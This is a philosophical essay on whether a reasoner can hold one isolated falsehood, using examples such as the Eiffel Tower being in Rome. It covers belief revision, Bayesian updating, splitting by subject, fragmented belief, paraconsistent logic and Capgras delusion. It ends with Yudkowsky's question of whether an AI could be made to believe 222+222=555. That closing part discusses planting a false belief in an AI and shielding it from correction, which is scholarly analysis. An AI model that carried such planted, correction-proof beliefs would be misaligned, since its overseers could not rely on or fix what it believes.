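The reasoner drops the falsehood at the third map. After the first two, it still believes the tower is in Rome, so it also believes both maps are wrong. After the third, it trusts all three maps again. If the second and third maps were copies of the first, they would add no evidence and the reasoner would keep the falsehood. A reasoner that had accepted the falsehood with a firmness of only 1 would have dropped it at the first map.

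This count assumes that a report's strength is a fixed amount of evidence. In Spohn's original rule, the number attached to a report was the firmness the reasoner ended up with. A single report of strength 2 against Rome would then leave the reasoner disbelieving Rome with firmness 2, however firmly it had believed Rome before. Prakash Shenoy pointed out that such a number describes the result of combining the evidence with the earlier beliefs, and proposed the version used here. In his version the order of the reports does not matter, whereas natural and lexicographic revision both favour the latest report.

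Spohn illustrates differences in the strength of evidence with the claim that there are tigers in the Amazon jungle. A sensational newspaper story supports it weakly, an article by a famous zoologist in *Nature* supports it much better, and travelling there and seeing the tigers supports it best.

Sceptics asked what these numerical ranks mean. Matthias Hild and Spohn answered that we can measure them by seeing which beliefs survive as a reasoner gives up several others in turn. This fixes the ranks except for the choice of unit, so 5 against 2 means the same as 10 against 4. It also partly answers Rott's complaint that explaining a reasoner's choices by entrenchment is circular, because we measure the ranks from contractions, in which the reasoner gives up beliefs, and use them to predict revisions, in which the reasoner accepts new ones.

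Credences give the same count if we express them as odds. The odds on a sentence are its credence divided by the credence in its negation. Under Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds by how much likelier the report is if the sentence is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log(likelihood ratio).

In base-10 logarithms, a firmness of 5 corresponds to odds of 100,000 to 1, and a report of strength 2 is 100 times more likely if the tower is in Paris than if it is in Rome. Three such reports lower the odds on Rome to 1,000 to 1, then 10 to 1, then 1 to 10. The credence in Rome falls from 0.99999 to 0.999, then 0.91, then 0.09.

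*On Transformations between Probability and Spohnian Disbelief Functions* (2013) lists a probabilistic counterpart for each of Spohn's axioms, but the two theories combine alternative explanations differently. If a map could be wrong in a thousand equally unlikely ways, a Bayesian adds up their probabilities, whereas in Spohn's theory the rank of "the map is wrong" is only that of the likeliest way. Having many possible excuses for contrary evidence therefore helps a falsehood survive in a Bayesian reasoner, but not in one that uses ranks.

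### What if the reasoner is certain?

When Carla saw no tower from her hill, she ruled out one possibility and rescaled her other credences. Bayesians call this conditionalization, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it as one of their two core norms. A reasoner with credence 1 that the tower is in Rome has credence 0 in every possibility where it is elsewhere. Rescaling can't raise a credence of 0, because 0 times any factor is still 0, so no evidence can lower the reasoner's credence in Rome.

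The evidence still changes other beliefs. Suppose Dora is certain that the tower is in Rome. She asks several tour guides whether it is in Rome or Paris, and they all say Paris. She thinks each guide has a 0.9 chance of being competent. A competent guide is right 99 per cent of the time, while an incompetent one guesses and is right half the time. The table compares Dora with Elena, who starts with a 0.99 degree of belief that the tower is in Rome.

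| Guides who have said Paris | Dora's credence in Rome | Dora's credence that a given one of them is competent | Elena's credence in Rome | Elena's credence that a given one of them is competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

Elena distrusts the first guide almost as much as Dora does. By the third guide, Elena has given up her belief about Rome and trusts all the guides slightly more than she did at the start. Dora's distrust is permanent and extends to every new guide who says Paris. Any other belief Dora holds only on the word of one of these guides also loses support.

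If Dora goes to Paris and sees the tower for herself, she has to doubt something other than the falsehood she is certain of. She might have thought there was one chance in a thousand that she would misperceive what was in front of her, and one in a million that something could be in two cities at once. She then becomes almost certain that she is misperceiving. But if her companions also see the tower and her camera records it, she may come to think it more likely that something can be in two cities at once. Certainty in one falsehood can thus lead her to doubt witnesses, then instruments, and eventually a law she would otherwise never have questioned.

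If she is also certain of the law, her eyesight and everything else involved, then she gave the observation a credence of 0. Conditionalization gives no answer in this case, because there is nothing left to rescale. AGM revision does give one, because it can remove any belief that is not a logical truth. *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* (Lin 2022) explains that the AGM axioms began as William Harper and Isaac Levi's axioms for changing certainties.

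A reasoner can become certain of a falsehood by treating it as evidence. If it conditionalizes on "the tower is in Rome", its credence in that sentence becomes 1 and stays there. In ranking theory, the same mistake would give "not in Rome" an infinite rank. Spohn's rule avoids this by attaching a finite strength to each report. He credits the idea to Richard Jeffrey, whose rule lets experience raise a credence without making it 1. Some Bayesians go further and hold that only logical truths and contradictions should have a credence of exactly 1 or 0.

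### Refusing the new information

So far the reasoner has had to accept each new sentence, or at least let it change the ordering or the numbers. In the credibility-limited revision of Hansson and colleagues, it can refuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the basic definition. Let C be the set of sentences that the reasoner finds credible. Writing K ? p for the result of offering it p:

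- if p is in C, then K ? p = K ∗ p;
- if p is not in C, then K ? p = K.

If "the tower is in Rome" is not in C, the set of sentences the reasoner treats as credible, the reasoner rejects it. A related procedure, selective revision, lets the reasoner accept only part of the new information.

Credibility-limited revision can also protect a falsehood once the reasoner has accepted it. If the reasoner comes to treat everything that conflicts with "in Rome" as not credible, it will reject every correction, however obvious. Unlike the lexicographic reasoner, it doesn't have to conclude that its maps are wrong, because it never accepts what they show. The falsehood therefore persists without doing new damage to the surrounding beliefs.

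Refused reports also leave no trace in this basic version, so a hundred have no more effect than one. In ranking theory, a weak report still reduces the firmness of the belief it contradicts. Suppose the reasoner believes with firmness 5 that the tower is in Paris and not in Rome, and hears a report of strength 2 that it is in Rome. It still believes the tower is in Paris, but with firmness 3. Two more independent reports of the same strength would lead it to believe, falsely, that the tower is in Rome. Spohn's term for a report too weak to change the belief by itself is "insufficient reason."

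### When does the truth win in the end?

Lin (2024), in *Convergence to the Truth*, reviews a tradition, dating back to the philosopher C. S. Peirce, that judges methods of reasoning by whether they would eventually reach the truth across a range of possible scenarios. In a case with two hypotheses, Rome and Paris, a Bayesian reasoner is practically guaranteed to reach the truth if four conditions hold.

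1. Its initial credence in Paris is above 0.
2. Independent evidence keeps arriving, and the evidence is not equally likely under both hypotheses.
3. The reasoner is right about how likely each piece of evidence is under each hypothesis.
4. It conditionalizes on all the evidence.

Its credence in Rome then approaches 0 with probability 1, however high it started. Dora doesn't meet the first condition, and a reasoner that refuses contrary reports doesn't meet the fourth.

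Bruno, who thinks that French officials lie about the tower, may fail the second. The hypothesis that the tower is in Rome and officials have faked all the evidence for Paris can predict the same maps, brochures and photographs as the hypothesis that it is in Paris. If he starts out thinking the cover-up is twice as likely as Paris, he will still think so after a thousand maps. Only evidence that officials couldn't fake would lower those odds.

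The third condition fails if the reasoner misjudges its sources. Someone who thinks officials insist on Paris more often when they have something to hide will become surer of Rome each time officials insist on Paris. Bayesians who see the same evidence can therefore come to disagree more, and *Essays on Learning and Induction* examines both this polarization and the conditions under which opinions merge. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two Bayesians who learn the same things will eventually agree closely if they agreed from the start about which possibilities have probability 0. The theorem doesn't guarantee that they will agree on the truth, and it guarantees agreement only with probability 1 according to their own initial beliefs.

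An accepted falsehood can survive an endless supply of contrary evidence if that evidence keeps getting weaker. Suppose the first report against Rome has strength 2 and each later report is half as strong as the one before, perhaps because each new author relies more on earlier books. Their total strength never exceeds 4, so a falsehood held with firmness 5 survives them all.

Even when all four conditions hold, they don't limit how long the falsehood can last. Overturning odds of 100,000 to 1 that the tower is in Rome takes three reports if each is 100 times as likely with the tower in Paris as with it in Rome, but 121 if each is only 10 per cent more likely.

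## Can a falsehood be separated from the beliefs around it?

The revision methods described so far treat all of a reasoner's beliefs as one set that any new sentence might disturb. But someone who changes her mind about the Eiffel Tower doesn't normally reconsider her dentist's phone number. If beliefs are divided into separate compartments, a falsehood might affect only the beliefs in its own compartment. Logicians have tried to divide beliefs by subject matter, and philosophers by the situations in which a person uses them.

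### Dividing beliefs by subject

Parikh's *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages* (1999) tries to fix a flaw in the AGM postulates for belief revision, which allow beliefs to change more than they should. Parikh writes that he had beliefs about his teeth, a coming election in India and where his children were. If he turned out to be wrong about his children, that should not affect what he believed about the election.

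Parikh made this precise by looking at vocabulary. Suppose the atomic sentences of a language fall into two groups, L₁ and L₂, with none in common. A belief set K splits between them if there is a sentence A that uses only L₁ and a sentence B that uses only L₂ such that K = Cn(A, B). The reasoner then has no belief that connects the two subjects, apart from what A and B already imply. Parikh's axiom P covers the case where a new sentence C uses only L₁:

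K ∗ C = (Cn(A) ∗′ C) + B.

Here ∗′ is a revision within L₁ alone. The reasoner revises what it believes about the first subject and adds back everything it believed about the second. Suppose someone believes only that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful. If she meets Susan and changes her mind about Susan's looks, she should still think that Barbara is rich. It would be different if she had believed that Barbara made her money as the agent of Susan, a beautiful model.

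A belief set can split in several ways, but one division is always the finest. Suppose a reasoner believes that it is Tuesday and that Ann or Bob has the key, and has no view on whether the shop is open. The finest division has one part for the day, one for "Ann has the key" and "Bob has the key" together, and one for the shop. Parikh proved that a unique finest division exists for finite languages. *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance* (Kourousias and Makinson, 2007) extended the proof to infinite languages and showed how to modify AGM operations to respect this division.

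Parikh showed only that his axiom is compatible with the six basic AGM postulates, and he doubted that the other two should hold. Pavlos Peppas and colleagues later showed that it is compatible with all eight. In *Distance Semantics for Relevance-Sensitive Belief Revision* (2015), they also worked out how a reasoner must rank possible worlds to obey the axiom. If one world conflicts with the reasoner's beliefs on a single subject, and another agrees with the first on that subject but also conflicts with the reasoner's beliefs on a second, the reasoner must rank the first world as more plausible. In *Full Characterization of Parikh’s Relevance-Sensitive Axiom for Belief Revision* (2019), Aravanis, Peppas and Williams found the matching conditions on entrenchment orderings.

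These conditions characterise a weak reading of axiom P. On this reading, when a reasoner revises its beliefs about one subject, its beliefs about other subjects survive but may influence the revision. The strong reading also rules out this influence. The weak reading is enough to allow an isolated falsehood.

### Two ways to describe the tower

Surprisingly, axiom P completely isolates the false belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The reasoner starts out believing that the tower is in Paris and France and not in Rome or Italy. These four opinions already imply the four laws ("not in Rome", for instance, implies the Rome law), so they generate the whole belief set. Because each opinion uses a different atomic sentence, the belief set splits into four parts. Axiom P then requires the reasoner to accept "in Rome" without changing the other three opinions. As usual, the reasoner must give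 up the one-city law and the Rome law.

However, the result depends on which sentences count as atomic. Parikh gives the example of believing that his children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to a movie together. His atomic sentences could be "Vikram is home" and "Uma is home", or they could equally be "Uma is home" and "either both are home or neither is". If he learns that Uma is home, the second pair lets him keep the belief that they are together and infer that Vikram is home too.

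The same can be done with the tower. Both rows of the table can express exactly the same claims, and the reasoner starts with the same beliefs in each.

| Basic sentences | Opinions at the start | Where axiom P puts the tower after "in Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| In Paris; in France; in Rome; in Italy | Yes; yes; no; no | Paris, Rome and France, but not Italy |
| In Rome; in exactly one of the two cities; in Paris if and only if in France; in Rome if and only if in Italy | No; yes; yes; yes | Rome and Italy, but not Paris or France |

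So the axiom can require either perfect isolation or a reversal of every opinion about the tower's location. *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (2022) shows that whether a belief set divides at all can also depend on the choice of vocabulary, since some sets that don't split do split after a translation. Separating beliefs by subject matter therefore requires first deciding which facts are basic, and logic doesn't determine which ones are.

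General laws restrict that choice. "Everything in Rome is in Italy" applies to every object, including those whose location the reasoner doesn't know. It cannot be replaced by one sentence about Rome and another about Italy, so the two words belong to the same part. Axiom P therefore no longer protects the belief that the tower is not in Italy.

### Independence between credences

For a reasoner with credences, the counterpart of a split is probabilistic independence. Two beliefs are independent if learning that one is true would not change the credence in the other. They are conditionally independent, given a third, if this holds once the reasoner knows whether the third is true. A Bayesian network is a diagram of such relations, which Judea Pearl developed in the 1980s. Each arrow runs from a variable to one that depends directly on it, and the probability of a complete state of affairs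 is a product of simple terms:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ),

where the parents of a variable are those with arrows pointing to it.

Suppose Carla, who looked for the tower from a hill above Rome, has a small network like this in mind before she looks:

- City → Country → Language of the signs at the tower
- City → Sight of the tower from the hill ← Clear air
- Height of the tower (no arrows)

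She considers only two locations for the tower, Paris and Rome. She assigns a probability of 0.95 to the signs being in Italian if the tower is in Italy, and 0.02 if it is in France. Someone then persuades her that the tower is in Rome, and her credence rises from 0.01 to 0.99.

| Belief | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The tower is in Italy | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| The signs are in Italian | 0.03 | 0.94 |
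| She will see it from the hill | 0.006 | 0.59 |
| The air is clear | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The tower is over 300 metres tall | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The falsehood changes three of these beliefs and leaves two unchanged. It affects her credence about the signs only through her credence about the country, so if something held her credence about the country fixed, her credence about the signs would not change either. Blocking one link would protect every belief that the falsehood can reach only through that link.

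Two independent beliefs can become dependent when new evidence arrives. Once Carla has looked and seen no tower, the more confident she is that the tower is in Rome, the more confident she must be that there was haze. A falsehood that did not affect a belief when she accepted it may therefore change that belief later.

### How finely does real knowledge divide?

One belief that connects two subjects is enough to merge them, as with Barbara and Susan. Many beliefs connect the Eiffel Tower to other subjects. Gustave Eiffel's company also built the frame of the Statue of Liberty, which links the tower to New York. The tower opened for a world's fair that marked the centenary of the French Revolution.

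A result about random networks suggests that a few links per belief are enough to join most beliefs into one part. Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved that when links join a large number of items at random, one connected group contains a sizeable share of them as soon as each item has more than one link on average. With an average of three links, the group contains about 94 per cent of the items. Beliefs are not linked at random, because they cluster by topic, but a few connections between clusters are enough to join those too. By Parikh's strict definition, an educated adult's beliefs probably form one very large part and some scattered small ones.

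Theories about different subjects can conflict even if the only vocabulary they share is logical. Parikh credits Sam Buss with observing that, in a language with a symbol for identity, one theory can imply that exactly two things exist and another that at least three do.

Axiom P doesn't protect a belief in the same part as the false one, but that belief won't necessarily change. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (2026) explains a theorem that William Craig proved in the 1950s. If two consistent theories contradict each other, one implies a sentence that uses only the words they share, and the other implies its negation. A false belief about the tower can therefore conflict with someone's knowledge of the French railways only over claims that both subjects can express, such as which city a traveller to the tower should get off at. What she knows about signals and track widths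 is safe in practice, although strictly it belongs to the same part.

In a real body of knowledge, a falsehood will therefore leave many distant beliefs undisturbed. It is much more likely to disturb close ones, such as beliefs about the tower's country, river and nearest station, but a falsehood about the tower would have to leave these unchanged to be isolated.

### Different beliefs in different settings

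A reasoner can also keep closely related beliefs apart by not using them together. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis says he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He never accepted the conjunction of all three. His beliefs were divided into two overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. Both fragments included the belief that the street and the railway were roughly parallel. When he put the fragments together, he concluded that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

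Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how Lewis would have behaved if asked which way was north. On Nassau Street he would have pointed across the street, and on the train he would have pointed along the tracks. No single set of beliefs explains both answers, even if the set is allowed to be inconsistent, because Lewis acted like someone who had two sensible maps and consulted one at a time, not like someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible. Egan takes up Seth Yalcin's suggestion that we think of a person's beliefs as an atlas.

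Two sets of beliefs can also guide a person at the same moment. Robert Stalnaker's example is a shrewd chess player who can't put his strategy into words. In Egan's version, the player is an expert who gives his classmates sincere but terrible advice while he plays. To describe such a person, we have to specify which beliefs guide which activities, and when.

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, do this with what they call an access table, which lists the information available to someone for each purpose. Their character Jack can say where Beatrice Ogden lives when he hears her name, but if someone asks who lives in apartment 23-H, he can't remember. Anna, who read that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and still planned to see it in Paris, would have a table like this:

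| Situation | Information available to Anna |
|---|---|
| Someone asks which city the tower is in | It is in Rome |
| She plans her weekend in Paris | It is in Paris, a short walk from the river |
| Someone asks which country built it | France built it |

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, develop a version of fragmentation in which a person has a separate set of credences for each choice they might face. Anna could then be 95 per cent sure of Rome in a quiz and 99 per cent sure of Paris in a travel agency.

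Fragmentation lets the false belief and the true ones coexist without the believer giving up any law, but it isolates the false belief less than it seems to. Lewis thought that each fragment contains all its logical consequences. If the fragment Anna uses in a quiz includes the law that whatever is in Rome is in Italy, then in a quiz she also believes that the tower is in Italy. In Lewis's example, his fragments shared the belief that the street and the railway were parallel, so the fragment he used for Nassau Street also had the railway running in the wrong direction. To keep the falsehood from affecting related beliefs within a fragment, the fragment would have to leave out the laws that connect them.

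### Why finite minds need compartments

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, argues that no reasoner with limited time and memory could do without fragmentation. He starts from the standard psychological distinction between long-term memory, which has no practical limit, and short-term memory, which holds about six items. People can reason only with what is in short-term memory, so to act sensibly they have to retrieve the right beliefs at the right moment, and they can't search their whole memory each time.

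A person with 100,000 beliefs has about five billion pairs of them, and checking one pair per second for contradictions would take almost 160 years. Checking pairs would also miss Lewis's mistake, since no two of his three beliefs conflict. Checking every group of three at the same rate would take about five million years.

Memory therefore has to keep related items together and search only where an answer is likely to be. As a result, people miss connections between compartments. At least ten years before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that moulds cause clear spots in cultures of bacteria, and that a clear spot means bacteria aren't growing there. They did not consider that moulds might release something that stops bacteria. Cherniak suggests that they had filed the first fact under laboratory nuisances and the second under theory. He therefore objects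 to Quine's web of belief, which suggests that a change in one belief automatically leads to the appropriate changes elsewhere.

Compartments can also be too small or too separate. If someone had many tiny ones, too few of her beliefs would interact for her to count as rational. If she had a few large ones that didn't interact at all, she would resemble several people sharing a body.

Cherniak's argument establishes that a finite reasoner will have some isolated falsehoods, but not that anyone could choose which ones. Good filing puts beliefs on the same subject together, so "the tower is in Rome" would normally end up next to "the tower is in Paris", where the conflict is easiest to notice. A planted falsehood is more likely to survive if the reasoner files it under something else, such as answers to quiz questions.

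The separation is also not very stable. Cherniak cites the psychologist William McGuire, who found that merely asking people to state their beliefs on related questions tended to make those beliefs more consistent. McGuire called this the Socratic effect. Anna lost her false belief this way when her friend mentioned Rome and her weekend plans in the same conversation. A separation can last much longer if the person has a reason to maintain it. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Cognitive dualism and beliefs as “dispositions to action” … a fragment* discusses scientists and physicians who rely on evolution in their work but reject it in their private lives, where rejecting it expresses loyalty to a community.

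### Reasoning with a contradiction

If the reasoner brings the conflicting beliefs together and keeps them all, the contradiction implies every sentence in classical logic, as it did under expansion. To see why, let A be "the tower is in Rome" and B be "the tower is made of cheese".

1. The reasoner believes A.
2. So it is committed to "A or B".
3. It also believes not-A.
4. "A or B" and not-A together imply B.

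In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not imply everything. Lewis describes several such logics, including Graham Priest's "logic of paradox", which allows a sentence to be true only, false only, or both. A negation is true if the original sentence is false, and false if the original is true. An "or" sentence is true if either part is true. An argument is valid if the conclusion is at least true whenever all the premises are.

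Suppose A is both true and false, and B is false only. Then "A or B" is true because A is true, and not-A is true because A is false, but B is not true. Inferring B from "A or B" and not-A is therefore invalid, so a reasoner who accepts both A and not-A is not thereby committed to B.

This logic allows the tower example to come out in a way that no classical revision could.

| Sentence | Value |
|---|---|
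| In Paris | True only |
| In France | True only |
| In Rome | Both true and false |
| In Italy | False only |
| Paris law; one-country law | True only |
| Rome law; one-city law | Both true and false |

Every law is at least true. The reasoner has added the belief that the tower is in Rome and kept all its laws and its opinions about Paris, France and Italy. It doesn't have to infer that the tower is in Italy, because "if it is in Rome, it is in Italy" amounts to "it is not in Rome, or it is in Italy", and reaching "it is in Italy" from that sentence would require the step that no longer works.

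Isolating the falsehood has drawbacks here too. The reasoner still believes that the tower is not in Rome, and it accepts the contradiction that the tower both is and is not there. It also loses a very useful form of inference, and not only for the tower. For example, it can no longer infer that the Colosseum is in Italy from "the Colosseum is in Rome" and the corresponding law. Priest later proposed a version that assumes as few contradictions as possible. This version restores ordinary reasoning wherever the reasoner's beliefs are consistent, so only reasoning about the tower is affected.

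Lewis denied that anything could literally be both true and false, and preferred to use fragments to explain how people cope with inconsistency. His fragments never produced the combined claim about Princeton, whereas the logic of paradox lets a reasoner join any two beliefs, including a contradictory pair. It is hard to see how such a combined belief could guide anyone, since a person who believes a tower is both in Rome and not in Rome would not know which ticket to buy to visit it.

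Chopra and Parikh (1999), in *An Inconsistency Tolerant Model for Belief Representation and Belief Revision*, combined several of these ideas. Their model divides a language into parts that may overlap, reasons classically and tolerates some inconsistency. It answers questions using Nuel Belnap's four-valued logic, in which the fourth value covers sentences that the stored information makes neither true nor false. Such a system could report that its information about the tower conflicts and still answer questions about the Colosseum normally.

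### What people with Capgras delusion do

Some people develop one very strange belief but otherwise think much as they did before. Psychiatrists call a delusion about a single subject monothematic. In Capgras delusion, which Joseph Capgras and Jean Reboul-Lachaux described in 1923, the patient believes that a look-alike has replaced someone close, often a spouse or parent. It can follow a brain injury, and argument seldom removes it. It therefore seems a strong candidate for a human belief that is both isolated and stable.

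Many patients fail to draw conclusions that seem obvious. The philosopher Tony Stone and the psychologist Andrew Young noted in 1997 that patients often don't search for the missing relative or go to the police, and that some get on well with the supposed impostor. Michael Alexander, Donald Stuss and Frank Benson described a man who, after a severe head injury, said that a second, nearly identical family had replaced his wife and five children. He was not angry with his first wife for leaving, and was glad she had found a substitute. He also conceded that his story was unbelievable and said he understood why his doctors doubted it.

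But the belief does spread. This man came to believe that he had a second family, and he had an explanation for how it got there. William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran described another patient, D.S., who took his father for an impostor and suggested that his real father might have hired the man to look after him. This ad hoc auxiliary hypothesis explained why someone he considered a stranger was behaving like a parent. Other patients act on the belief by refusing to live with the supposed impostor, and a few have attacked or killed the person.

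D.S. thought his parents were impostors when he saw them, but accepted them as genuine on the telephone. These beliefs are consistent, because the real father could be on the telephone while an impostor is in the kitchen. The delusion is usually explained by damage that removes the feeling of familiarity a loved one's face normally produces. If a voice still produced that feeling in D.S., he had different evidence in the two settings. That would explain his different responses without dividing his beliefs into fragments that are active in different settings.

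A patient who doesn't search for his wife is better evidence of fragmentation, though he may have other reasons for not searching. An injury that dulls his feelings may remove his urge to look, or he may believe, like the man with two families, that she left of her own accord. Clinicians' reports seldom show which explanation is right, because clinicians rarely record which everyday beliefs the patient has kept. The reports also tend to describe striking cases, so nobody can tell from them how often patients act on the delusion.

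Capgras delusion therefore shows that a person can keep a bizarre falsehood for a long time while most other beliefs stay in place. Patients often invent new beliefs to accommodate the falsehood, however, so the delusion does not show that the beliefs closest to it stay in place. Each time a patient sees his wife, the missing feeling also seems to confirm that she is somebody else, whereas someone misinformed about the Eiffel Tower gets no such repeated confirmation.

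### Is a walled-off belief still a belief?

Some philosophers take the patients' inaction as a sign that they don't really believe what they say. The opposite view, that delusions are beliefs, is called doxasticism. Bongiorno's *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* examines a defence of it based on the theory that people automatically believe any claim they represent in their minds. If that theory is right, it takes very little to acquire a belief, and failing to act on a belief afterwards doesn't show that the person never held it.

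Norby raises a similar doubt about fragmented beliefs in general, arguing in *Against fragmentation* that they explain nothing. To predict what Lewis will do, we need to know which fragment is active, but calling a fragment active only means that it is guiding what he does. The explanation then reduces to the claim that he acts as if the railway runs north–south whenever he is disposed to act that way. Psychologists might discover what brings each belief to mind, but then their findings would explain his actions without the fragments. Elga and Rayo accept that a table with a separate row for every action would be useless, but they answer that a few broad conditions covering many actions do explain something. For example, one gap in Jack's memory accounts for all his failures to greet his neighbour by name.

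Norby also argues that the idea of fragmented belief blurs the difference between believing something and going along with it. Suppose you tell me that the man with the gold tooth stole my hat. I know the tooth isn't gold, but I let it pass and talk for a while as if it were. I don't believe the tooth is gold, yet I act as if it were in one setting and not in others, which is all that a fragmented belief requires. A language model that uses a planted falsehood in one setting and rejects it in another may likewise be going along with the falsehood rather than believing it.

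One difference is whether the person has anything to correct when the settings meet. Lewis discovered that he had been wrong about Princeton and changed his mind. If someone points out that the tooth isn't gold, I have nothing to correct, because I already knew. By this test, Anna believed that the tower was in Rome, since her friend's remark was news to her and she dropped the idea. Her belief passes only because it responded to her other beliefs once they came together. A falsehood that stayed separate even then would fail the test, and would look more like something she had agreed to say.

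Belief may also come in degrees other than degrees of credence. Schwitzgebel (2008) discusses people who sincerely say that all races are intellectually equal but often behave as if they were not. He thinks it is not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't. Cherniak's standard is similarly loose, since it requires a believer to draw only some of the useful inferences and remove only some of the inconsistencies. Mrs T, who could say that McKinley was assassinated but not whether he was dead, had fallen below any such standard. Anna was well above it, because inside a quiz she could have used her false belief to work out the country, the language and the currency. Her belief in Rome would have been a full one there, but the beliefs around it would have changed too.

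## Could a capable reasoner believe one wrong sum?

Anna could be wrong about the Eiffel Tower's location for an afternoon because little she did that day depended on it. A mistake in arithmetic is harder to contain, because a few rules generate every sum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), once asked people why it would be hard to make an artificial general intelligence that believed 222 + 222 = 555. So many of them disliked the framing that he stopped asking.

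### Hard or impossible?

Yudkowsky has repeatedly denied that the puzzle rules out a capable mind that believes one wrong sum. In a written debate about the dangers of AI in 2021, he told Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, that someone with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. His reason was that the textbook would contain simple methods that work in practice. He repeated the point a few days later, puzzled that people kept taking him for a fatalist. Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI who moderated the debate, agreed that sufficient mastery would make such a mind possible, but added that ordinary training tends to produce true beliefs.

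In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, MIRI's Yudkowsky imagines a system that has practised arithmetic until it has learned the structure common to all the problems. Someone then tries to get it to say that, as a special case, 222 + 222 = 555. Yudkowsky thinks this might work on problems like those used in training but would very probably fail on new ones far outside that range. He says at the start of the list that none of its difficulties is impossible to overcome in principle, so his claim is that the false belief would be unstable and hard to produce with known methods.

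One reader found even the possibility horrifying, because if a superintelligence could keep believing a wrong sum through all its reflection, a reasoner that started with a self-protecting error might never escape it. The reader added that, to keep the error, the superintelligence would have to avoid relying on the sum, justify avoiding it, and have an answer for everyone who pointed out the mistake. The false sum would then be stable but not isolated, because the justifications would be further false beliefs.

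### What follows from the sum

Suppose a reasoner accepts the false sum and can still add in the ordinary way.

1. 222 + 222 = 555, by the new belief.
2. 222 + 222 = 444, by ordinary addition.
3. So 444 = 555.
4. Subtracting 444 from both sides gives 0 = 111.

The error also spreads to neighbouring sums. For example, if 222 + 222 is 555, then 223 + 223 must be 557, because it is 2 more. But adding 223 and 223 directly gives 446.

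The damage depends on which other rules the reasoner keeps. The usual laws of addition, subtraction and multiplication are, by themselves, consistent with 0 = 111. Combined with it, they imply that two numbers are equal whenever they differ by a multiple of 111. That leaves 111 different numbers, the possible remainders after division by 111, arranged in a circle like the hours on a clock. Since 222 and 555 are both multiples of 111, the false sum reduces to 0 + 0 = 0, which is true. This arithmetic is consistent but useless for counting, because an empty warehouse and one holding 111 boxes would have the same number of boxes.

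Counting numbers also obey the rule that zero follows no number. If 111 is zero, then zero comes straight after 110, which contradicts the rule. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction, so a classical reasoner that accepts both the rule and the claim that 111 is zero is committed to every sentence. A paraconsistent logic does not allow that inference.

The reasoner can also avoid the contradiction by rejecting step 4. To get from 444 = 555 to 0 = 111, it has to subtract 1 from both numbers 444 times, relying each time on the rule that different numbers are never followed by the same number. Without this rule, it can keep the numbers from 0 to 443 unchanged, then count from 444 to 554 and return to 444. Every sum with a total below 444 is still correct, but 1,000 is the same number as 445.

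AGM theory doesn't offer a better way to accept the sum. A reasoner can accept that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by moving to possible worlds where it is, but there is no possible world where 222 + 222 = 555. If the reasoner's logic includes arithmetic, the sum is a contradiction, and a reasoner that must accept it ends up believing everything.

### An exception at a single point

A more precise repair changes the operation instead of the numbers. Let x ⊕ y be 555 when x and y are both 222, and x + y in every other case. This definition is consistent, and ⊕ gives the right answer to every sum but one.

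In 1982, the philosopher Saul Kripke discussed a similar operation, "quus", which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. He asked what makes it true that someone who had only added numbers below 57 meant "plus" by the plus sign rather than "quus". A system trained on sums that didn't include 222 + 222 would raise the same question, since its examples would fit + and ⊕ equally well.

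The exception breaks several laws. In ordinary addition, raising one of the numbers by 1 raises the total by 1:

x + (y + 1) = (x + y) + 1.

But 222 ⊕ 221 is 443, 222 ⊕ 222 is 555 and 222 ⊕ 223 is 445. The total jumps by 112 and then drops by 110.

Someone who believes that 222 + 222 = 555 can also get different totals for the same list, depending on the order in which they add it. Suppose a bill has three items, for 100, 122 and 222. Starting from the top, the first two come to 222, and adding the third gives 555. Starting from the bottom, 222 and 122 come to 344, and adding 100 gives 444. The totals differ in this way for all 221 ways of splitting the subtotal of 222 into two positive whole amounts for the first two items.

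| What the reasoner gives up | What the numbers are like | What 1,000 equals |
|---|---|---|
| Zero follows no number | A circle of 111 numbers | 1 |
| Different numbers are followed by different numbers | Normal up to 443, then a loop of 111 numbers | 445 |
| Adding 1 to a number adds 1 to the total | All the usual numbers, with one odd sum | 1,000 |

The last option changes the fewest answers, but it may not produce a false belief. If the reasoner uses the plus sign to mean ⊕, as Grünbaum's scientist used "buttermilk" to mean arsenic, then "222 + 222 = 555" is true in its language. The reasoner is wrong only if it believes that 555 is the answer under real addition, the operation that gives the total number of bolts in two boxes of 222.

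A reasoner doing practical work would also have good reason to work around the exception. It could multiply both numbers by 4, add 888 and 888 to get 1,776, and divide by 4 to get 444. Because ordinary addition is useful, a capable system would probably develop some version of it under another name and use ⊕ only when asked about that one sum.

### Would the mistake survive?

A commenter on Yudkowsky's list argued more generally that a capable AI needs some process for learning from its mistakes, one that detects failed predictions and changes whatever led to them. To make the AI keep believing that 222 + 222 = 555, its builders would have to protect the belief from this process, and then protect that safeguard from it too.

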